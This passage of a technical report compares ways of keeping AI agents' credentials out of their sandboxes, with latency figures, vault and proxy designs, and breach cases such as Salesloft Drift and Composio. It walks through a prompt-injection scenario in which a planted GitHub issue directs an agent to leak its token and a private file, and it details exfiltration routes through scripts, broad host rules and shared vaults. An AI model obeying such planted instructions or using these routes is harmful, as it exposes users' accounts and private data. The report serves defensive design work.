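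The researchers estimated that the proxy added 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to each tool call, while the model typically took 2 to 15 seconds per turn. The delay was too small to notice in the total running times, which ranged from 22 seconds shorter to 7 seconds longer with the proxy than without it. They attribute the shorter times to ordinary variation in the model's speed.

This proxy only passed messages along. Looking up tokens in a vault or replacing placeholders would take additional time. The comparison with the model's speed also fits the first design better than the second, because an agent usually makes a few MCP calls per turn, while a script in the sandbox may send a thousand requests in a row without involving the model. A delay of 0.1 seconds per request would then add 100 seconds.

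*CapSeal* (2026) reports a more direct test of a research system, also called CapSeal, in which a broker holds the secrets and makes web and SSH requests for the agent. Its developers timed 500 web requests and 500 SSH requests for each system they compared. Direct requests were fastest, and CapSeal was the fastest of the systems that used a broker. The web test opened a new connection for every request, so each took longer than it would in a program that reuses connections. The SSH test excluded login time. The developers also used simplified local versions of the two outside systems, so the ranking is weak evidence of how complete products would perform.

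Anthropic reports that its redesign cut the typical wait for the first word of a response by about 60%, and the wait in the slowest 5% of cases by more than 90%. The speedup came from a change in when containers start, not from the vault. A session used to wait for its container to start, but now the harness starts one only when the model needs it.

The proxy can also make requests fail that would otherwise have worked. Docker's proxy, for example, masks custom secrets it has just inserted if they appear in the response, including in several encoded forms, because a service may repeat a request's headers in an error message. But masking can make a response unreadable to the program, and the proxy returns a 502 error for partial downloads and for compression formats it doesn't support.

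Other failures appear later than they should. Anthropic doesn't check a credential when the developer stores it, so a mistyped key first causes an error in the middle of a session, and the session then continues without access to the service. In automated builds, if nobody has approved a credential that an added component needs, Docker starts the sandbox without that credential and prints a warning. An unattended job can then run for some time before it fails.

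Anthropic lets developers check the validity of an OAuth credential before or after a failure. The result is `valid`, `invalid` if the user has to log in again, or `unknown` if the authorization server is temporarily unavailable. Anthropic can also notify the application when a refresh fails, so the application can ask the user to log in before the next scheduled job.

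## What credential injection leaves exposed, and how the designs compare

Credential injection prevents the theft of a secret but not its misuse. A proxy that keeps a GitHub token out of the sandbox still adds the token to every request that fits its rules. It can't distinguish a request made for the user's task from one prompted by an instruction that a stranger planted in an issue.

Programs in a Docker sandbox can't copy a private SSH key held by the host's SSH agent, but they can request signatures made with it. An attacker who controls the sandbox can therefore log in to any server that accepts the key, if the network rules allow the connection, for as long as the sandbox runs. With a copy of the key, the attacker could log in from anywhere until someone removed the key from those servers.

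### One planted instruction, four designs

Suppose a user asks an agent to label new issues in Acme's public repository, `acme/app`. The agent's GitHub credential has the `repo` scope, which also covers Acme's private repositories. One issue contains a hidden instruction to post the agent's GitHub credential in a comment and copy a file from a private repository into another comment. Assume the model obeys.

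If the credential is a personal access token in an environment variable, both parts succeed. The attacker reads the token in the comment and can then use it from their own computer to read and change every repository it covers. Stopping the agent or deleting the comment doesn't end this access, which lasts until the token expires, which may be months away, or its owner revokes it at GitHub.

If a local harness holds an OAuth token, the model has no token to post, because the MCP client adds it after the model has finished writing. But an agent with an unrestricted shell may be able to open the file where the harness stores its tokens. An attacker could then get an access token that lasts perhaps an hour and a refresh token that can renew it for months. Revocation ends this access, as does reuse detection if the attacker and the user's agent both try to refresh. A sandbox that hides the token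 store prevents this theft, but the private file still leaks if the harness has tools for reading files and posting comments and runs them without asking the user.

With a vault and a tool proxy, the model has no way to reach the token, so only the file leaks. The attacker can plant more text to try to trigger more tool calls, but each call depends on the model following the planted instructions again. These attempts end with the session, but the published file remains public until someone deletes it, and others may have copied it by then.

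When a network proxy replaces a placeholder with the real token, a model that posts its credential reveals only the placeholder. But a script in the sandbox can still send GitHub any request the token permits, including requests that no tool supports. The script can send these without the model, so it could copy every private repository while the model continues to label issues. This access ends when the sandbox stops, but interrupting only the conversation may leave the script running.

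### Restricting what the agent can do

A token limited to the issues in `acme/app` would have protected the private file in all four designs. But someone has to set up a separate credential for each kind of job, and some services don't offer permissions that narrow. A vault can't add the missing limits. hi120ki points out in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* that if a Slack token can both read channels and write messages, Anthropic's vault has no setting that restricts it to reading. The application has to request fewer scopes when the user logs in.

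A tool proxy can restrict the tools instead. In an example from OpenAI, a session that looks for open bugs gets only two of GitHub's tools, `search_issues` and `issue_read`, so it can't publish anything through GitHub. According to hi120ki, Managed Agents lets developers allow a tool, block it or require a person to approve each call. Tool lists can still be too coarse. The labelling job needs `issue_write`, which can also edit an issue's text, so the agent could publish the private file there.

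The rule therefore has to cover a call's arguments as well as the tool. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026) argues that a gateway should make this decision for each request, because the MCP specification leaves it open. Tigera sells software that does this, but the specification does leave the decision open.

A network proxy can apply similar rules to ordinary web requests. In an invented notation, the rules for the labelling job might be:

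```text
allow  GET   api.github.com/repos/acme/app/issues
allow  GET   api.github.com/repos/acme/app/issues/*
allow  POST  api.github.com/repos/acme/app/issues/*/labels
deny   everything else
```

The agent can now read issues and add labels, but it can't post a comment or open a private repository. Someone has to write these rules for each service and update them when its API changes. The rules also don't work for interfaces that receive every request at one address, such as MCP, where a proxy has to read the body of a request to find out which tool it calls.

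Human approval can catch what the rules miss. A user who sees the full text of a comment may notice that it contains source code. But users tire of frequent approval prompts, nobody is available to approve actions when a job runs at night, and a script that makes a thousand requests can't stop for each one. Approval works best for a few actions that are public or hard to reverse.

### Permitted calls that create new access

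Misuse can outlast the session if the agent creates new access, for example by adding a key to a repository or starting a cloud machine that has its own credentials. Revoking the original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new access.

Some cloud providers already check for this. Zhu and Wang note that Amazon separates permission to start a machine from permission to give that machine a particular role. Their proposal covers other new resources too, and it withholds new credentials until a separate check. After that check, the agent receives only a handle, and a broker checks again at each use. If the provider's evidence about the new resource is missing or unclear, the broker refuses to activate it.

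In the researchers' tests, the reference version accepted all 20 legitimate sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. When they connected a staged version to Docker, none of the 16 unsafe sequences started an unauthorized container. These results show that the logic works on cases they defined in advance. The guarantee also assumes that every new resource passes through the broker, which needs a separate adapter for each provider.

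### Leaks through approved services

A service that repeats a request's headers in its response can send the real secret back into the sandbox. Docker masks secrets in responses but warns that this can't guarantee secrecy. Its filter doesn't inspect WebSocket messages and can miss a secret split across several fields. It also covers only custom secrets, so a GitHub token supplied through Docker's built-in GitHub support isn't masked. The simplest precaution is to keep testing and debugging services off the list of approved hosts, though this makes faults harder to investigate from inside the sandbox.

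Replacing placeholders in request bodies carries a similar risk. According to Docker's *Credentials*, the proxy originally replaced a custom secret's placeholder anywhere in traffic to the approved domain, until Docker limited replacement to chosen headers. Anthropic's reference documentation shows that a developer can turn off body replacement for an existing credential.

An approved service can also receive stolen data. Many customers share the same host, and a host rule doesn't check whose account a request uses. If the planted text includes a key for the attacker's own account, a script could upload the user's files to that account. For its built-in services, Docker overwrites the authentication header, so such an upload should carry the user's credential instead of the attacker's. This blocks uploads to the attacker's account, but data could still leak if the user's account can write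 to public pages. Path rules can restrict requests to the company's own projects, but the credential settings at OpenAI and Anthropic accept only host names or addresses, without paths. Their customers would need another proxy or a custom tool to enforce path rules.

The most serious mistake is a host rule that includes a server the attacker controls, because the proxy then sends that server the real secret. Anthropic and Docker accept wildcards such as `*.example.com`. If `example.com` lets customers create subdomains, an attacker can create one that matches. OpenAI requires exact host names, which avoids this, but a developer has to list every host a service uses.

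If a developer lifts Anthropic's host limit, only the sandbox's network policy restricts where the secret can go. When hi120ki reviewed the service, that policy allowed nearly every destination by default. With both settings open, an attacker could use a planted instruction to steal the secret, much as they could if it were stored in an environment variable.

### Stolen session tokens and shared vaults

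Someone who stole a Managed Agents session token might be able to call tools with every credential attached to that session, but couldn't read the credentials. This access should end with the session. Developers can limit it by attaching only the vaults a task needs and by keeping sessions short, though with short sessions a long job has to start new ones.

According to Anthropic, a session's vault credentials apply to every agent in the session whose definition includes the matching MCP server. An agent that reads unfamiliar web pages should therefore not have the issue tracker in its definition, even if another agent in the same session needs it.

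An Anthropic API key gives much wider access than a session token, because it works with every vault in its workspace. In hi120ki's example, Bob starts a session with Alice's vault instead of his own, and the agent then edits Alice's Notion pages for him. A vault can have a label with its owner's identifier, but Anthropic doesn't check the label when someone starts a session.

hi120ki recommends giving only administrators access to Anthropic's console, and has published an interface through which other users can register their own credentials. The interface identifies each user through the company's login and selects the matching vault. The company has to run and secure this extra service, which holds an API key that opens every vault in the workspace. Separate workspaces would limit the damage from a stolen key, but administrators would have more of them to maintain.

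### When attackers reach the stored tokens

A vault also collects many users' tokens in one place. The best-known theft of tokens stored this way began at Salesloft, whose Drift product runs chatbots on company websites. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records.

According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that connected Drift to other services. They used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce customers between 8 August and at least 18 August. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift on 20 August, but didn't mention stolen tokens at the time.

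Google's security researchers described the theft six days later in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They at first connected it only with Salesforce, but on 28 August they advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Larsen put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700 in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. The attackers had valid tokens, so they didn't need a flaw in Salesforce, and they automated the copying with a Python program.

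Similar thefts followed. In June 2026 attackers broke into Klue, a market research platform, with an old test credential that nobody had disabled. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) dates the start of the attack to 11 June and reports that the attackers added code that collected OAuth tokens. Millward's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (2026) reports that Klue noticed unauthorized activity the next day. Salesforce didn't cut off the integration until 17 June. The affected customers included the security companies Huntress and Tanium.

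SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the thefts at Salesloft, Klue and Gainsight to the criminal group ShinyHunters. Its total of up to 700 victims over a year is hard to reconcile with Google's figure for Drift alone, although Google counted organisations that were only potentially affected.

### The Composio breach

The 2026 case closest to the designs in this report is the breach at Composio, which stores credentials for AI agents and runs their tool calls. Composio (2026) disclosed it on 21 May and described the attack in stages:

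1. The attacker tried many exploits, apparently generated with a language model, and got into an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's systems.
2. Through that tool they reached the automated systems that repair broken connectors.
3. They registered malicious tool definitions and eventually ran their own code in the sandbox where Composio executes tools.

Composio listed 5,001 leaked GitHub connections and about 40 to other services, some of them its own test accounts. It said these made up 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of roughly 1.7 million. The attacker probably also had access to a cache of 5,241 API keys that customers use to call Composio.

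The breach also reached users of products built on Composio. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) states that the attack didn't touch Hyperagent's own systems but affected a small number of its customers' GitHub tokens. Those customers had given access to Hyperagent, but Composio had stored the tokens.

Keys for the models are exposed in the same way. In October, a breach of the coding agent OpenCode's web console may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

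These cases show that one vault break-in can expose customers who made no mistake themselves. The agent's sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the attacker takes the tokens from the service that was supposed to keep them out of the sandbox. The cases don't show how often vaults fail, because companies whose vaults haven't been breached don't publish incident reports.

### Encryption keys that the vault doesn't hold

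Encrypting the stored tokens doesn't help if an attacker controls a program that can decrypt all of them. *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) describes how to avoid this in agentgateway, an open-source proxy. Data keys encrypt the tokens, and a master key protects the data keys. The master key never leaves a separate key management service. In the strictest version, a broker decides which decryptions to permit, so an attacker who takes over the vault's controller can't simply read every user's token.

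This adds a service that must be available whenever an agent needs a credential. It can also be hard to run for many users, and Posta wrote a follow-up about when individual decryption permissions stop scaling.

Composio now lets customers hold the encryption keys. Composio's *Two questions every security review asks us* describes a setup in which only a proxy in the customer's own cloud handles decrypted credentials. The customer can make every stored credential unusable at once by revoking the master key, but a decrypted token that an attacker has already copied would still work at GitHub. The customer also has to run and protect the proxy, and arrange the setup with Composio.

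### Revocation, short lifetimes and logs

Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault doesn't revoke it at the provider, so a thief's copy keeps working.

Revoking access can be awkward because OAuth's usual revocation request includes the token, which neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's vault returns. If the vault has renewed the login, the application's own copy of the token may be out of date. The user may then have to remove the application in the provider's settings. A hosted product should test this procedure before an incident.

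Composio's response shows how much work revocation can take. It revoked tokens across about 100 services and contacted more than 50 providers about the rest. It couldn't revoke most API keys that its customers' users had supplied, so those users had to replace them at each provider. It also couldn't revoke some OAuth tokens; Google, for example, refused to revoke certain tokens that a company's administrator had approved, even though they still worked. Composio also deleted its own customers' older API keys, which broke any application that hadn't switched to a new key.

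Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen access token works. They do much less against misuse through the proxy, because the proxy renews the token for as long as the agent runs and copying a file takes seconds. They also don't stop a thief who has the refresh token. Shorter lifetimes mean more refreshes, and agents stop working sooner if the authorization server goes down.

Restricting where a credential works can help even if the credential lasts for months. After its breach, Composio limited existing API keys to the network addresses each customer had recently used. A thief could not then use a stolen key from another address, but legitimate requests also failed when a customer's address changed.

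Logs help the owner find out what an attacker did. Composio asked affected customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May, which they could do only if they had records for those hours. MCP doesn't require anyone to keep such records. Tigera points out that 200 agents behind one application can share a single client identity, so the provider's log may not show which agent made a call.

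Managed Agents records each tool call with its arguments and results. When hi120ki reviewed it, it didn't monitor processes inside the sandbox, so the log could include the command that started a script but miss what the script did. A network proxy can log the script's requests to outside services. Detailed logs may contain private data, so they need protection too, and someone has to read them. The use of a stolen OAuth token is hard to spot in any log because the thief uses the same interfaces as the real application.

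### Which design fits which user

The table compares the four designs, assuming that the model follows the attacker's instructions.

| Threat | Key in an environment variable | OAuth token in a local harness | Vault with tool proxy | Placeholder with network proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text asks for the credential | Attacker gets the key | Attacker gets tokens if the model's tools can read the store | No credential within reach | Attacker gets the placeholder |
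| Planted text asks for a permitted action | Any request the key allows | Any tool that runs without approval | Any tool that runs without approval | Any request the key and the proxy's rules allow |
| Attacker's access after the agent stops | Until expiry or revocation | The same if tokens leaked | None, unless the agent created new access | None, unless the agent created new access |
| Service repeats the request's headers | Adds little, since the key is already exposed | Token may enter the model's context | Token may enter the model's context | Secret may enter the sandbox |
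| Host rule is too broad | Key can go to any reachable host | Token is tied to one MCP server | Token is tied to one MCP server | Attacker's server may receive the secret |
| Theft of a session token or platform key | No such token | No such token | Use of the attached vaults, or of a whole workspace | The same, on a hosted platform |
| Break-in where credentials are stored | One user's key | One user's tokens | Many users' tokens | Many users' secrets if hosted, one user's if local |

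For a single developer, a local harness with OAuth is usually enough, as long as the agent's shell runs in a sandbox that can't read the token store. A local placeholder proxy can supply keys to command-line programs without adding the developer's secrets to a large shared vault. A key in an environment variable is reasonable only if it gives access to very little, such as a test repository.

A vault with a tool proxy suits a hosted product best, because the product has to store many users' tokens anyway. The tools limit the agent's actions more narrowly than a list of hosts would, and each call leaves a record. Placeholders are useful for programs that have no MCP server, but they should be replaced only in headers and only for exact host names. The product also needs to match each user to their own vault and have a tested way to revoke tokens at the provider.

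A company with many employees can combine a tool proxy with enterprise-managed authorization, so that administrators decide centrally which servers each group may use. It should deny employees access to the keys that open shared vaults, require approval for the riskiest actions and store the logs where the agents can't change them. Holding its own encryption keys makes sense if the company has staff to run the key service, because agents that depend on the vault stop working when that service fails.
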